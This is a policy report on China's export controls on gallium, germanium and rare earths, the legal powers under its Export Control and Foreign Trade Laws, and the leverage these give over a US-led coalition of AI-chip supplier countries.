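# China's Export Controls on Critical Minerals and AI Technology, and the Leverage They Give Against a Compute-Supplier Club

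## What is supplier leverage, and who holds it in AI hardware?

Supplier leverage is the bargaining power a country gains from being able to withhold what others need. No country can make artificial intelligence (AI) hardware on its own, so several have some of this power. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan design and make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. China refines most of the world's rare earths (a group of 17 metals) and nearly all of its gallium, which are needed for chips, magnets and data-centre equipment. Since 2022, governments on both sides have used this leverage by imposing export controls.

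### Licences and bans

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods or technology abroad, or requires a government licence to do so. Many listed goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Unlike a ban, a licence requirement allows trade to continue, but each exporter has to apply, usually naming the buyer and the purpose, and officials can approve, delay or refuse the application.

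China has used both a licence requirement and a ban to restrict exports of gallium, a soft metal used in some kinds of chips. According to Schnebele (2026) in *Gallium*, written for the US Geological Survey (USGS), China introduced controls in August 2023, banned all exports to the United States in December 2024, and lifted the ban for one year in November 2025. The 2023 controls required export licences, and this requirement remained after the ban was lifted, so American buyers again had to wait for permits.

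A licence requirement can restrict exports almost as much as a ban. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) reports that China exported 36,656 kilograms of germanium metal in the first nine months of 2023, 18,787 in the same months of 2024 and 7,520 in 2025. The first drop came before China banned sales to the United States, though buyers who stocked up ahead of the August 2023 licences may account for part of it. Licensing also gives the government information, because any official who reads the applications learns who buys what. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, an advocacy briefing on American exposure to Chinese rare earths, argues that Beijing used its licensing in 2025 to map other countries' defence suppliers as well as to extract concessions.

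### When a chokepoint gives power

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain held by so few suppliers that buyers cannot quickly replace one that refuses to sell. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, gave the standard account of how states exploit such steps. They argue that economic networks tend to grow lopsided because newcomers connect to whichever hub already has the most connections. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, and can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages for some 11,000 financial institutions. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, summarizes the idea as an actor using its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. Supplier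 leverage is the bargaining advantage a seller gains in this way.

*How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman 2026) puts the threshold for a true chokepoint near 90% of the market, held by one country or a few close allies. Buyers must also lack a short-term substitute. In January 2020, the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China. Chinese export curbs emptied American shelves, but within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. By contrast, a typical rare-earth mine takes nine years to reach production.

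Fishman's remaining test is that the seller must hurt the buyer far more than itself. China earned about $3.4 billion from exports of rare earths and magnets in 2024. He compares that with a USGS estimate that losing 30% of the supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would cut American output by 2.2%, or more than $600 billion. This comparison somewhat overstates the seller's advantage, because it sets lost revenue against a modelled loss to a whole economy and leaves out any retaliation by the buyer. But the gap is so wide that it would remain even after large corrections.

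Farrell and Newman add that the state also needs laws and agencies that let it direct its own firms. They point out that the United States had jurisdiction over the main hubs of the internet but no domestic institutions that would have let it order other countries cut off. China once had a similar gap in minerals. When it squeezed Japan's supply of rare earths in 2010, it did so informally, and some observers doubted that there was any systematic restriction. Since then, according to Farrell's newsletter, Programmable Mutter, China has built a formal regulatory apparatus deliberately modelled on the American one.

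Farrell and Newman's theory excludes commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure. It covers refined rare earths only because they have few suppliers. A bank stays with SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas a motor maker would buy dysprosium from anyone who could deliver it at the right purity and price. Buyers are tied to China by cost, skill and the time it takes to build a plant. Those are real barriers, but money can lower them, so leverage over minerals should erode faster than leverage over payments.

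### The chip chain and its controls

Companies in several countries contribute to making an AI chip. American companies lead in design, and Nvidia has more than 85% of the market for AI chips by Fishman's count. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced designs, using lithography machines that print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea supply most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Japanese companies are leading suppliers of silicon wafers and of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that take the pattern. The Payne Institute's *Strategic Intervention to Rebuild Semiconductor Minerals Capacity in the West* (2026) describes a broadly similar supply chain, with the United States also strong in manufacturing equipment and China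 dominant in the critical materials at the start of the chain.

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and many of the tools for making them, to China. The rules also covered chips from foreign factories through the foreign direct product rule, which controls foreign-made products whose makers used controlled technology. But Dutch and Japanese companies also sold chipmaking machines, and Washington needed their governments to restrict those sales. Japan imposed export controls on 23 types of equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands, which had already kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China, extended its licence requirement in September 2023 to the better models of the previous generation.

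Farrell and Newman describe this situation, in which hubs lie in several jurisdictions and the states that own them may have to coordinate before any of them can exploit the position. The United States and its allies, for example, could cut others off from SWIFT only as long as they agreed.

The chip controls were also meant to keep the US ahead of China. Fishman classes them as attrition, and quotes Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, on keeping "as large of a lead as possible". A control that Washington would not lift in any deal denies China chips but gives American negotiators nothing to trade. The second Trump administration has been divided on this. One camp wants tighter limits, while another wants to sell China enough chips to make it dependent on them, and only the second approach builds supplier leverage for later.

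### China's share of the materials

Published figures for China's position disagree largely because they cover different steps in the chain and different groups of metals. The rare earth figures below come from the USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026) and two publications of the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* covers the four elements that matter most for magnets, and *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment put critical mineral security* (2026) has the newest refining figure. Tolcin gives no world total for germanium because most producers do not report their output, so the germanium estimate comes from S&P Global (2026), a market-data company.

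| Material and step | China's share | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rare earths, mining | 69% | 2025 | USGS |
| Magnet rare earths, mining | 60% | 2024 | IEA |
| Magnet rare earths, refining | 91% | 2024 | IEA |
| Rare earths, refining | 85% | 2025 | IEA |
| Sintered permanent magnets | 94% | 2024 | IEA |
| Primary gallium, production | 99% | 2025 | Schnebele |
| Germanium, refining capacity | over 90% | 2026 | S&P Global |

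China's share of rare earth production rises from mining to magnet-making. Its position is weakest in mining, but a country that mines its own ore still depends on imports if it can't process enough of it. In 2022 the United States mined 42,500 tons of rare earths in concentrate, more than a tenth of world output, but its plants produced only 95 tons of compounds and metals, and it relied on imports for over 95% of what it used of these. By 2025 American plants had raised their output to 8,900 tons, but imports still met about two-thirds of demand.

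Rare earths occur mixed together in the same ore and are so alike chemically that separating them is the main technical difficulty in producing them. One plant separates the mixed concentrate into individual oxides, and others reduce the oxides to metal, blend the metal into alloys, and press and heat the alloy powder into magnets. Each step takes special equipment and experienced staff. The IEA estimates that refining projects for critical minerals cost from 20% to more than 150% more to build outside the dominant supplier country, and about 50% more to run. China's magnet makers, whose share of world production was only about half in 2005, also give its refiners a large domestic market. In 2023 China banned the export of its technology for processing and refining rare earths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*, so a competitor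 now has to develop the methods or find them elsewhere.

China's share of refining fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, slightly below Fishman's threshold. That fall is a poor guide to China's position in the heavy rare earths, the scarcer elements, such as dysprosium and terbium, that keep magnets working at high temperature. According to *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026), the United States imported all of its supply of these elements in 2025, and no American company produced them in sustained commercial quantities.

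### By-product metals

Almost nobody mines gallium or germanium as a main product. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains an average of 50 parts per million of gallium, which producers recover while processing the ore. Germanium comes mostly from the residues of zinc processing, and some comes from coal. Supply therefore follows the output of those industries. If the price of germanium doubles, no one opens a mine for it, and zinc producers often decide against installing a line to recover something that S&P Global describes as dwarfed by the zinc business.

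China's lead in gallium is thus a by-product of its heavy industry, and it grew as Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped primary production between 2013 and 2016. Chinese plants made roughly 900,000 kilograms in 2025 and had capacity for 1.6 million, so they could flood the market if a competitor appeared. Trade statistics understate US dependence on China. The United States bought only 18% of its gallium metal directly from China in 2021–24 and more from Canada and Japan. But 99% of primary gallium comes from China, so much of what those countries sold must have started there as raw metal or scrap.

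The markets for these minerals are small, which makes China easier to replace. American industry consumed about 19,000 kilograms of gallium in 2025, and a few new plants could supply that much. But the minerals are by-products, so the plants depend on smelters or refineries that process other materials, and lose their supply if those close. Outside China, these industries are struggling. The IEA reports that copper smelters outside China ran at less than 70% of capacity in 2025, against about 85% in China, and that the fees zinc smelters earn for treating ore have turned negative.

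### The club and the question

The two sets of controls grew up side by side:

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| August 2020 | China adds recommendation algorithms to its Technology catalogue, a list of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts |
| December 2020 | China's Export Control Law takes effect |
| October 2022 | The United States requires licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools bound for China |
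| July 2023 | Japan controls 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
| August 2023 | China requires licences for gallium and germanium |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands widens its controls on lithography machines |
| December 2024 | China bans gallium and germanium exports to the United States |
| April 2025 | China requires licences for seven rare earths and their magnets |
| October 2025 | China announces wider rare-earth controls, including rules for goods made abroad |
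| November 2025 | China suspends the October package for a year but keeps the April controls in force; it also lifts the gallium and germanium ban for a year |
| January 2026 | China tightens controls on dual-use goods bound for Japan |
| 2026 | China proposes to list frontier AI models, the most capable kind |

A compute-supplier club is a group of countries that make AI chips, the machinery to produce them or their inputs, and that coordinate on who may buy them. The American, Dutch and Japanese controls of 2022 and 2023 formed a loose club, and Pax Silica, a US-led coalition launched in December 2025, is the closest to a formal one. Such a club has to keep several governments in agreement, each with its own companies to protect, while China can tighten or relax its mineral controls on its own. China can also treat members differently, licensing magnets for one and withholding them from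 another. Do China's chokepoints give members of a club that excludes China enough reason to weaken it or leave? Would that leverage last once other countries start replacing Chinese supply?

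## What powers does China's Export Control Law give the government?

The Export Control Law lets the Chinese government decide which goods, technologies and services need a licence to leave the country, who may receive them, and what buyers may do with them. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed the law on 17 October 2020, and it took effect on 1 December. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) was the main drafter, according to NPC Observer's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China*. MOFCOM now licenses exports of dual-use goods under detailed regulations that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in 2024.

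### From quotas to security licences

China has controlled exports of some chemicals, munitions and nuclear materials since the 1990s. The law firm Steptoe describes those early controls as ministry-level rules focused on stopping the spread of weapons. China handled rare earths separately, through export duties and quotas.

The United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's export limits on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2012. China defended its quotas as a way to conserve an exhaustible resource, which Article XX(g) of the GATT, the WTO's main agreement on goods, allows. A WTO panel rejected that defence in March 2014. It found that the quotas did not relate to conservation and did not work together with limits on production or consumption inside China, according to InforMEA's *China — Measures Related to the Exportation of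 Rare Earths, Tungsten and Molybdenum*. The panel also rejected China's environmental defence of its export duties. The WTO's Appellate Body upheld the panel on all significant claims in August 2014, according to the US Trade Representative's *Measures Related to the Exportation of Rare Earths, Tungsten and Molybdenum*.

The GATT restricts export licences as well as quotas, so China still needs an exception for its present system. Article XXI fits because it lets a country take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain listed circumstances, which include supplying a military and an "emergency in international relations". China does not have to show that it limits its own use of gallium or dysprosium, but it must connect them to security. That may be why MOFCOM stresses military uses even for unlikely goods. In October 2026 a spokesperson said that tunnel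 boring machines had "a clear dual-use nature", according to Xinhua's *China imposes export controls on tunnel boring machines, adjusts dredger-related measures* (2026).

The WTO's security exception has limits. In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could review whether an emergency existed. But the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing it.

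### What the government can control

Article 2 of the law covers dual-use items, military products, nuclear items, and any other goods, technologies or services related to national security and interests or to non-proliferation, according to the official English text in China Justice Observer's *Export Control Law of China (2020)* (2020). It also covers technical data about controlled items. Legislators added the technical data provision late, and some of them suggested that it should cover source code and algorithms, according to Hogan Lovells' *Final version of China's Export Control Law will take effect* (2020).

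The law also treats it as an export when a Chinese citizen or company provides a controlled item to a foreign person or organization, even if the item does not cross the border. Pillsbury's *China's Export Control Law Formally Enacted* (2020) compares this rule to the "deemed export" in American law and warns that it could affect what Chinese and foreign employees of the same company may tell each other.

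Under Article 9, the authorities publish a list of controlled items. They can also put temporary controls on anything outside the list for up to two years, with approval from the State Council, either alone or jointly with the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The 2024 regulations allow two extensions, according to *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. An unlisted good could therefore stay under temporary control for up to six years.

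Article 10 allows outright export bans, again with high-level approval. A ban can cover all exports of an item, or only those to one country, company or person. This is the legal basis for treating members of a compute-supplier club differently.

Article 12 requires a licence for every listed or temporarily controlled item. Under a catch-all clause, an exporter also needs a licence for an unlisted good if it knows or should know, or the authorities have notified it, that the good could help to make weapons of mass destruction, be used for terrorism, or endanger China's national security or interests. Officials can therefore stop a shipment of almost anything by telling the seller that it needs a licence, without first changing a public list.

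### One licence application

To sell gallium to a chipmaker in Germany, a Chinese refiner must apply to MOFCOM with the contract, a technical description or test report, proof of identity for its managers, and documents that show who will use the gallium and for what. MOFCOM can demand that a German government agency issue or certify the end-user documents. The chipmaker must promise not to change the use or pass the gallium to anyone else without MOFCOM's permission.

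Officials then weigh the factors in Article 13, which include national security and interests, international obligations, the sensitivity of the item, the destination, the end user and the exporter's credit record. The regulations give MOFCOM 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide, but the review can take longer. The count begins only when MOFCOM accepts the application, and it excludes time spent on expert opinions, technical identification and visits to the buyer. If the export would significantly affect national security and interests, the application goes to the State Council and the deadline no longer applies.

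If MOFCOM agrees, the refiner will usually get a single-item licence, which covers one export to one end user and lasts at most a year. An exporter with a working compliance system, a record of such exports and fairly stable customers can apply for a general licence, which covers repeated shipments for up to three years. MOFCOM can slow trade without refusing applications by limiting exporters to single-item licences. In August 2026 it ordered case-by-case review of drone exports to the United States and withdrew the easier forms of licence, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026).

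Customs will not release the gallium without the licence. After the sale, the refiner has to report the gallium's shipment, arrival and use, and keep the records for at least five years. MOFCOM can suspend a licence it has granted if the Article 13 factors change significantly. Those factors include China's own view of its interests, so a buyer with a licence is still exposed to political disputes.

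If MOFCOM refuses, the refiner can ask for an administrative review. Under Article 41 the result of that review is final, so the refiner cannot take the refusal to court.

The fine for exporting without a licence is five to ten times the value of the illegal business for sales of 500,000 yuan (about $74,000) or more, and the exporter may also face criminal charges. Since September 2026, MOFCOM and other authorities have also been able to stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if their violations may endanger industrial or technological security. Article 31 lets anyone report a suspected violation, and in June 2026 MOFCOM set out how to do so for strategic minerals (Xinhua, *China improves handling of reports on violations concerning export control*, 2026).

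### Lists of foreign buyers

Article 18 creates a restricted list of foreign importers and end users. MOFCOM can add a company that breaks its end-use promises, uses controlled items for terrorism, or "may endanger national security or interest". Chinese exporters may not sell controlled items to a listed company unless MOFCOM approves an exception, and the fine for doing so is twice the fine for unlicensed exports. A listed company can apply for removal once it no longer meets the grounds for listing, but MOFCOM decides whether to remove it.

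The 2024 regulations added a milder watchlist for buyers who do not cooperate with checks. Exporters can still supply these buyers, but only under single-item licences, which require a risk assessment and have no deadline for a decision. In June 2026 MOFCOM put 20 Japanese entities on the restricted list and 20 more on the watchlist, according to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026).

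### Goods made and sold abroad

Article 44 makes foreign companies and individuals liable if they break China's export control rules and thereby endanger its security or interests, or obstruct non-proliferation. But the law's fines are written for exporters and the firms that serve them, so the restricted list is the more practical tool against a company with no presence in China. Article 45 applies the law to the transit and re-export of controlled items, but it does not explain when a foreign product with Chinese contents is covered.

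The 2017 consultation draft, *中华人民共和国出口管制法（草案征求意见稿）*, was clearer than the final law about foreign products. Article 64 would have covered them once Chinese controlled items reached a set share of their value, similar to the de minimis rule in the United States. The final law left this provision out.

The State Council brought the idea back in Article 49 of the 2024 regulations. MOFCOM can now require people outside China to follow the rules when they transfer any of these to countries, companies or individuals that it specifies:

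- Foreign-made dual-use items that contain specified Chinese dual-use items, such as a German magnet with Chinese dysprosium in it.
- Foreign-made dual-use items whose makers used specified Chinese technology or other dual-use items, such as a magnet from a German plant that runs on a Chinese process.
- Specified Chinese dual-use items themselves, such as dysprosium that a German trader resells.

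Covington's *China Promulgates New Dual-Use Export Control Regulations* (2024) compares the first of these to the American de minimis rule and the second to the foreign direct product rule. But Article 49 specifies no percentage, so MOFCOM can set the threshold as low as it likes. The article has no effect until MOFCOM invokes it, as it did for rare earths in October 2025 with Announcement No. 61.

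### A separate law for technology

China's entries on AI algorithms are in the Technology catalogue, which is based on the Foreign Trade Law of 1994 rather than the Export Control Law. *Foreign Trade Law (Revision)* (Wei, 2025) compares the old text with the version in force since 1 March 2026. Article 18 gives the grounds for restricting trade, Article 20 directs MOFCOM and other departments to draw up catalogues, and Article 21 requires licences for restricted technology. Separate regulations on technology import and export contain the details.

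| | Export Control Law | Foreign Trade Law |
|---|---|---|
| Main list | Dual-use control list | Technology catalogue |
| Detailed rules | 2024 dual-use regulations | Technology import and export regulations |
| Grounds | National security and interests, non-proliferation | Twelve grounds, including security, scarce resources and new domestic industries |
| Technology export | Transfer out of China, or supply by a Chinese person to a foreign one | Transfer out of China through trade, investment or cooperation |
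| Lists of foreign companies | Restricted list and watchlist | Unreliable entity list |

Technologies outside the catalogue can leave China freely. Under the original rules, the exporter of a restricted technology needed the ministry's consent before signing a contract and a licence after signing it, according to China Economic Review's *Import or export contract licence to import restricted goods*. This let the government intervene while a deal was still under negotiation.

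The Foreign Trade Law gives broader grounds for restrictions than the Export Control Law, and the recent revision widened them. The old text let China restrict imports to build up a domestic industry. The new text drops the reference to imports, so on its face it allows export restrictions for the same purpose. A new final clause allows restrictions in any other circumstances where they are necessary. An official who wants to keep a technology in China for commercial reasons can justify doing so much more easily under this law than under the Export Control Law.

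The Foreign Trade Law also supports the unreliable entity list, which China announced in 2019 and for which MOFCOM issued rules in September 2020. A foreign company can be listed for endangering China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or for doing serious damage by breaking off normal dealings with a Chinese company or discriminating against one. The penalties include fines, bans on trade and investment, and limits on staff entering or working in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Issues New Export Control Law and Related Policies* (2020). The restricted list, by contrast, blocks only dual-use items.

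Earlier versions of the Foreign Trade Law allowed countermeasures against countries but did not expressly let MOFCOM act against foreign companies. The new Article 40 expressly gives it that power (Covington, *China Amends Foreign Trade Law to Expand Countermeasure Toolkit*, 2026). If a chip-equipment maker in a compute-supplier club drops a Chinese customer to comply with American rules, it could fall under Article 40, and China could then shut it out of the large Chinese market.

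### Security or retaliation?

China describes the law as a tool for security and non-proliferation. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Export Controls* (2021) calls export controls "a standard international practice". It also criticizes what Baker McKenzie's *China's Export Control White Paper and Its Attitude Toward Foreign Sanctions Compliance* translates as "export control small circles", a term that countries outside a compute-supplier club could fairly use to describe it.

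Much of the law's text fits the official account. End-user certificates and catch-all controls on items that could be used in weapons of mass destruction are standard in export control. Items from multilateral non-proliferation lists still made up most of China's dual-use lists in 2022, according to Chambers' *China Export Controls, Sanctions and Customs Supervision (2022)* (2022), before China introduced the mineral controls.

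But the law goes well beyond non-proliferation. Its December 2019 draft, the National People's Congress's *出口管制法（草案）征求意见*, put non-proliferation first among its purposes. The final version puts national security and interests first, without defining either. The official explanation of the 2017 draft, *中华人民共和国出口管制法（草案征求意见稿）起草说明*, also listed protecting scarce strategic resources as an aim. This aim is close to the conservation argument that had failed at the WTO three years earlier.

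Critics focus on Article 48, which allows China to take countermeasures against any country that endangers its security or interests by "abusing" export controls. The Congressional Research Service reads it as a justification for tit-for-tat retaliation. The drafting history supports this reading. The 2017 draft allowed China to answer "discriminatory" export controls in kind. Legislators removed that clause in 2019. Frank Pan, a trade lawyer in Shanghai, said the government did so to reduce hostility with the United States (Bermingham, *Trade war clues sought in China's 'ambiguous' new export control law*). A broader version returned in October 2020, after Washington had moved against Huawei and TikTok. Article 48 does not define abuse, set any procedure, or limit the response to export controls.

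Even so, Article 48 gave China little new power. The Foreign Trade Law already allowed it to answer discriminatory trade restrictions, and Article 10 of the Export Control Law lets it ban controlled exports to any country in the name of national security or interests. China can also retaliate through its restricted list. In June 2026 MOFCOM added ten American companies to the list, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are building rare-earth supply outside China. The announcement cited security and non-proliferation, but a spokesperson also called the move a response to an expanded American list of Chinese military companies, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). The critics are right that China can use the law to retaliate, but it doesn't need Article 48 to do so, because "national security and interest" is broad enough to cover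 most disputes.

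## How have the gallium and germanium controls worked since 2023?

China first used mineral controls in the chip dispute on 3 July 2023, when MOFCOM and the customs administration announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. Deloitte's *China imposes export controls on gallium and germanium related Items* (2023) counts 14 listed items, eight based on gallium and six on germanium. According to IEA's *2023 Export controls (gallium and germanium)* (2024), they include the two metals themselves, gallium arsenide and gallium nitride (compounds used in radio chips, lasers and power electronics), and the germanium dioxide and tetrachloride used in optical fibre. The list ranges from raw metal to wafers but does not include finished chips.

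China announced the controls nine months after the American chip rules of October 2022 and about four months after the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join them. MOFCOM cited national security and named no target. But LexBlog, which publishes commentary by law firms, reports that a former vice minister of commerce told China Daily the controls were "just the beginning of China's countermeasures" and that tougher chip restrictions would bring more. On 17 October 2023 the United States tightened its chip rules, and three days later China announced that graphite exports would need licences. On 2 December 2024 the United States restricted more chipmaking equipment, and the next day China banned gallium and germanium sales to the United States.

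*China's mineral export restrictions* (Wachtmeister, 2025) concludes from this timing that the early controls were mainly a response to the chip restrictions. The one-day gap in 2024 is hard to explain otherwise. The link is weaker for July 2023, and Wachtmeister names other possible motives, such as keeping mineral prices low for Chinese manufacturers and limiting supply to Western arms makers.

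### From licences to a ban and back

Under the 2023 rules an exporter needed a licence for each transaction, and approval could take 60 working days or longer, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Releases Latest Export Control Measures On Gallium And Germanium* (2023). Buyers rushed to stock up before the rules took effect. Global Times reported that China exported 7.58 tons of gallium products in July 2023, nearly five times as much as in June, and none in August. On 21 September MOFCOM announced that it had granted the first licences (Xinhua, 2023).

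Exports to some countries resumed in October 2023. In the Chinese customs data that Wachtmeister analysed, however, shipments of both metals to the United States and the Netherlands stopped when the controls took effect and had not resumed by October 2025. China had therefore cut off American buyers 16 months before it announced a ban on exports to the United States.

The Dutch case is harder to interpret. The Netherlands had joined the chip controls, but so had Japan, which kept receiving both metals. Before China's controls, most of its raw gallium exports went to the Netherlands. If traders bought much of that gallium for resale, the new requirement that every export have a committed end use could have been enough to stop them. Schnebele notes that this requirement made it difficult to rebuild stocks outside China.

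China imposed the ban through Announcement No. 46, available in English as MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024). Its first clause prohibits exporting any dual-use item to American military users or for military uses. Its second clause bars exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials (such as synthetic diamond) to the United States "in principle", and orders stricter checks on the buyers and uses of graphite. The announcement also makes any person or organization, in any country, liable for passing Chinese-made items to American buyers in breach of these rules. Earlier Chinese export regulations had no such broad ban on re-export, according to Thomson Reuters.

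After the American and Chinese presidents agreed to a trade truce, China suspended the second clause from 9 November 2025 to 27 November 2026 (ChemRadar (2025)). It has since extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The ban on exports to military users stayed in force (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)). This ban can also affect civilian orders, because a chipmaker that supplies both phone companies and the Pentagon has to persuade MOFCOM that none of the metal will end up in weapons.

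The 2023 licence requirement also remained, and suspending the ban had no visible effect on gallium shipments for a year. Chinese customs data show no shipments of gallium metal to the United States since June 2023. Chinese officials approved the first shipment since then around the time the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to three people who spoke to Reuters (AsiaOne's *China approves first US gallium shipment since 2023, sources say* (2026)). It was for less than one ton, which is at most about 5% of what American industry uses in a year.

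### How much China exported

Wachtmeister compares average monthly exports before the controls, from January 2022 to June 2023, with those from January 2024 to October 2025. Exports of raw ("unwrought") gallium fell by 66%, but those of worked ("wrought") gallium fell by only 4%. USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) reports that worked metal made up 68 of the 94 tons of gallium metal China exported in 2022. Weighting by those 2022 shares, total exports of gallium metal fell by about a fifth.

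Monthly exports have varied widely around the average. China exported more than 15 tons of gallium in October 2025, about twice the monthly average for 2022, but only three kilograms in April 2026.

Germanium exports fell further and have not recovered. Wachtmeister finds a drop of 60% over the same periods. China exported 3,581 kilograms in the first half of 2026, 29% less than a year earlier, according to 金融界's *中国上半年金属锗出口3581千克，同比减29%，6月增546%* (2026), an automatically generated note on customs data. That is about 600 kilograms a month, compared with about 4,100 a month in the first nine months of 2023. Tolcin reports that Russia was the largest buyer in the first nine months of 2025, with 28% of the total.

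Licences did not always cut exports this much. China's exports of natural graphite were 2% higher after the controls than before, and its exports of artificial graphite 19% higher, while prices fell. The graphite market is larger and has more suppliers, and demand from electric-car makers had been weaker than expected. The controls on antimony, a metal used in munitions and semiconductors, had effects more like those on gallium and germanium. Exports of the raw metal fell by 94%, and European prices peaked in June 2025 at more than five times their January 2023 level.

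### Prices inside and outside China

Gallium prices rose everywhere, but much more outside China. By October 2023 the Chinese price was 18% higher than in July and global prices were 68% higher, according to the US International Trade Commission (USITC). The Chinese price rose from $240 per kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, and later fell back. In Europe the spot price (for immediate delivery) peaked in 2025 at 365% above its level before China announced the controls. Chinese chipmakers could therefore buy gallium for much less than their European competitors.

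Spot prices overstate what most companies paid, because many buy on long-term contracts. The average price of gallium metal imported into the United States rose by 59% between 2023 and 2025.

Germanium's spot price in Europe rose by 400% from before China announced the controls to its peak. The controls may not account for all of that, because much of the increase came a year after they took effect, when the price was also rising inside China. But from mid-2025 the European price kept rising while the Chinese price slipped, which is clearer evidence that the restrictions were responsible.

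### American imports and rerouting

The American figures below come from Schnebele and Tolcin. Those for 2025 are estimates.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US imports of gallium metal (kg) | 11,400 | 11,400 | 11,000 | 25,000 |
| US imports of germanium metal (kg) | 14,000 | 22,000 | 21,000 | 7,000 |
| US imports of germanium dioxide (kg of germanium) | 15,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 17,000 |
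| Average price of US gallium imports ($ per kg) | 432 | 365 | 439 | 580 |
| Average European price of germanium metal ($ per kg) | 1,294 | 1,392 | 1,991 | 4,100 |

American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, although China's ban was in force for most of that year. Reported consumption rose only slightly, from 18,700 kilograms in 2024 to 19,000 in 2025, so some of the extra metal probably went into stocks. Imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell by an estimated 24%.

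Germanium was harder to get. Imports of the metal fell by two-thirds in 2025, and increased imports of germanium dioxide made up for less than half of the loss. Tolcin thinks American buyers bought more dioxide to get ahead of possible tariffs on Canadian goods.

Customs data are consistent with some Chinese metal reaching the United States through other countries, but do not prove it. Plants outside China produced only about 9 tons of primary gallium in 2025, while the United States imported 25 tons. The rest must have come from recycling, stocks, or Chinese metal that passed through another country. Recycling alone could explain the gap, since USGS estimates that plants outside China recovered about 105 tons of gallium from manufacturing scrap in 2021–22, including 25 tons in Canada. Canada and Japan, which mostly sell recycled gallium, have supplied more of the American market since the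 ban. But USGS could only estimate how much of the scrap recycled abroad comes from China, because trade codes group gallium scrap with other waste.

Germanium trade data show more possible signs of re-exporting. Before the controls, China sent fairly large amounts to Hong Kong, and those shipments stopped when licensing began. Wachtmeister suggests that traders there had been re-exporting the metal to countries that China now restricted. Chinese exports to Belgium rose sharply after August 2023, then fell to zero from May 2025. American imports of germanium metal, for which Belgium is one of the main suppliers, similarly held up in 2024 and collapsed in 2025. But Umicore, a large germanium refiner in Belgium, had its own reasons to buy.

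Tolcin attributes the American drop in 2025 to China's ban. But Chinese customs had recorded no direct shipments to the United States since licensing began in August 2023, so there was little direct trade left for the ban to stop. If the ban caused the drop, it probably did so through its rule against resale, which gave Belgian and German companies a reason to stop selling Chinese germanium to American customers.

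### The modelled cost of a full cutoff

USGS estimated in 2024 that if China stopped exporting gallium and germanium to every country for a year, U.S. gross domestic product (GDP) would fall by $3.4 billion, with a range of $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion. Stopping only gallium exports would cost the U.S. $3.1 billion, about 0.013% of GDP, and stopping only germanium exports would cost $0.4 billion.

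The researchers first calculated how much metal the rest of the world would lose. In the gallium case:

1. Countries outside China had about 169 tons available in 2022, of which 159 were net imports from China.
2. Known stocks in the United States, Japan and South Korea would replace 15 tons, leaving a gap of 144.
3. Idle plants outside China would add 77.5 tons within the year, cutting the gap to 67 tons, or 39.5% of the original supply.
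4. The price would rise until buyers gave up that much. From past data, USGS estimated that a 1% price rise cuts gallium demand by 0.53%. The new price is therefore 0.605 to the power of −1/0.53, or about 2.6 times the old one.

USGS then assumed that the United States would lose the same share of its gallium as everyone else. It assigned all American gallium use to the semiconductor industry and estimated that 7% of the industry's output needs the metal. It used tables of what 405 American industries buy from one another to find the pattern of production closest to 2021's that the remaining gallium could support. Semiconductor makers accounted for just under half of the estimated GDP loss, and the rest fell on their customers and other industries, including makers of circuit boards, car electronics and computers.

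Restrictions on germanium did less damage because other countries had more stocks and spare plants. Those countries would have only 5.5% less germanium, at a price 26% higher, and stocks could cover the loss of up to 58% of China's net exports.

Events since 2023 have only partly tested these estimates, because China never stopped exporting completely. Even so, European spot prices for both metals rose by more than the central estimates. The idle gallium plants did not reopen, and production outside China was about 10 tons in 2022 and 9 tons in 2025. Both results make the upper end of the range more plausible for a complete cutoff. In the pessimistic case for gallium, with smaller stocks and less spare capacity, the price rises almost fifteenfold and the loss reaches $8.2 billion.

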